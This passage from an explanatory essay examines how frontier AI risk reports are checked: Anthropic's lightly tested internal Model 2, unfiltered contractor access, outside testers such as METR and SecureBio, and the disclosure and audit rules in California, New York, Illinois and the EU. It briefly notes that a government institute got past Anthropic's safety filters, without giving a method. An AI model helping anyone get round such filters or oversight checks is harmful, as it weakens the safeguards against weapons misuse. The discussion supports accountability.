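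How much more capable Model 2 was than Mythos 5 depends on the measure. On Anthropic's general index, Model 2 was about 1.5 points ahead, with wide error bars. Mowshowitz estimated this as about a month of progress, and probably an underestimate. On a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's past research, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes Anthropic's summary that Model 2 was better in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable".

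None of those results concerns weapons, and Model 2 had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-launch tests. The review before staff began using it was much shorter. It consisted mostly of discussions among senior people and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic did limit its use at first to places with better controls.

Keeping a model inside the company removes most potential attackers, but not employees or thieves. The setting that switched off the filters on contractors' platforms was meant for internal use, so at least some staff probably use models without those filters. Anthropic does not claim that it could stop a state from stealing the weights. It had already placed Mythos 5 near CB-2, so a slightly stronger model with fewer tests is not obviously safe. Anthropic should run at least its biology tests on any internal model that outperforms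 the ones it sells.

The reports also arrive late. The August report came out a month after its cut-off date of 15 July. If staff had started using a new model on 16 July, and Anthropic had then waited the full six months before its next report, the public might not have heard of that model for seven months. A company that issues no risk reports has no regular occasion to mention such models.

### Who does the checking

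Unlike private testers, government institutes don't depend on the company for income and can use secret information, as the NNSA does in its classified nuclear tests. But they usually publish little about particular models. Readers know about the UK AI Security Institute's success against Anthropic's filters mainly because Anthropic disclosed it.

Companies also bring in specialist testers such as SecureBio and Deloitte, and SecureBio has published its own account of GPT-6.2 Astra. But the company still decides what testers see, when they see it and usually what they may publish. Governments are starting to hire some of the same testers. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop tests for biological threats, after an earlier contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This gives regulators tests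 that no AI company designed for its own model. But only a few organisations have the necessary expertise, so a regulator may have to rely on a tester that also works for the companies.

Some reviewers study the company's argument, including the evidence it didn't publish, rather than testing the model. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that Anthropic's policy requires such reviews in certain circumstances. The reviewers must know AI safety, have reasons to be honest and have no major conflicts of interest. They see the full text or nearly all of it, and they publish their opinion of the company's reasoning. In other cases, Anthropic has promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside reviews, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which quotes the policy.

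Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but did not use it. A review seems especially necessary for this report because it had to correct the company's earlier conclusion about weapons. Mowshowitz thought the trust should at least request a review next time.

MCNAIR cites SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as the minimum standard for outside assessment and calls for similar assessments for every major launch.

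### What METR's review found

METR, one such reviewer, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this argument partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and it gave METR unpublished material.

METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It had several objections:

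- The survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and the wording may have influenced the replies.
- METR's own earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it automated all of it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the verdict if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

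The most useful finding was that Anthropic was probably right that the risk is low, but for reasons it had not shown. A reviewer who only said whether the risk is low would have missed this. It matters because a weak argument that reaches the right answer for one model may not do so for the next. The miscounted reply is a small error, but a reader of the public summary could not have spotted it.

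Anthropic was expected to revise the public report in response to the review, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for the planned changes. In the updated review, METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

The review appeared in May, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and too late to influence the launch. METR's agreement depended partly on what had happened in those months. A reviewer of the weapons section could not use that kind of evidence. If a model could automate research, somebody would probably notice within months, but we would expect a few months without a biological attack even if the model were dangerous. The published evidence for a weapons verdict therefore has to be sufficient by itself, which makes an early review more valuable for weapons than for research.

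### What the law requires

A law can require a company's statement to be true, to be public, or to pass an outside check. American state laws have mostly required the first two.

| Law | Main duties for large developers | Kind of assurance |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each new model; make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | True and published |
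| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, and reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours | True and published |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Published, then checked |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Send the regulator a report on each of the most capable models, usually with tests by outside evaluators | Partly checked, but not always published |

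Under SB 53, a company must state how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessment, but it doesn't have to use any. The company may redact text to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, as long as it gives the reason where it can and keeps the full version for five years. Large developers must also regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but the public doesn't see those summaries.

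The ban on false statements is limited because it exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic overlooked 50,000 contractors when it gave its February rating of "very low", but it seems to have believed the rating, so the dispute would be about whether that belief was reasonable. Proving that "low" is false is also hard when the company has never attached a number to the word. Such a ban mainly deters companies from lying about facts, such as whether they ran a test.

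According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a small sum for such a company, so the embarrassment of a public finding may deter it more than the fine.

Illinois goes further, with the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). But the leading labs launch new models every few weeks or months, so a yearly audit will mostly examine decisions that can no longer be changed, though it could still improve later ones.

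The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code must normally have independent evaluators test a model for severe risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. There are exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies send their full report to the AI Office, which can demand more information or run its own tests, but they publish a summary only where it is needed to deal with the risk. European officials may therefore know much more than a reader of the model card.

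The United States has no comparable federal system. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that the country has no comprehensive federal rules requiring review before launch, third-party audits or security for model weights. In June 2026, Anthropic itself proposed that the law require leading developers to use external evaluators and disclose their results, risks and incidents.

An audit's value will depend on the question the auditor has to answer. In February 2026, an auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had described its filters in the way its framework required might well have found nothing wrong. An auditor who asked for a list of every route to an unfiltered model, and tried each one, would have had a good chance of finding the contractors.
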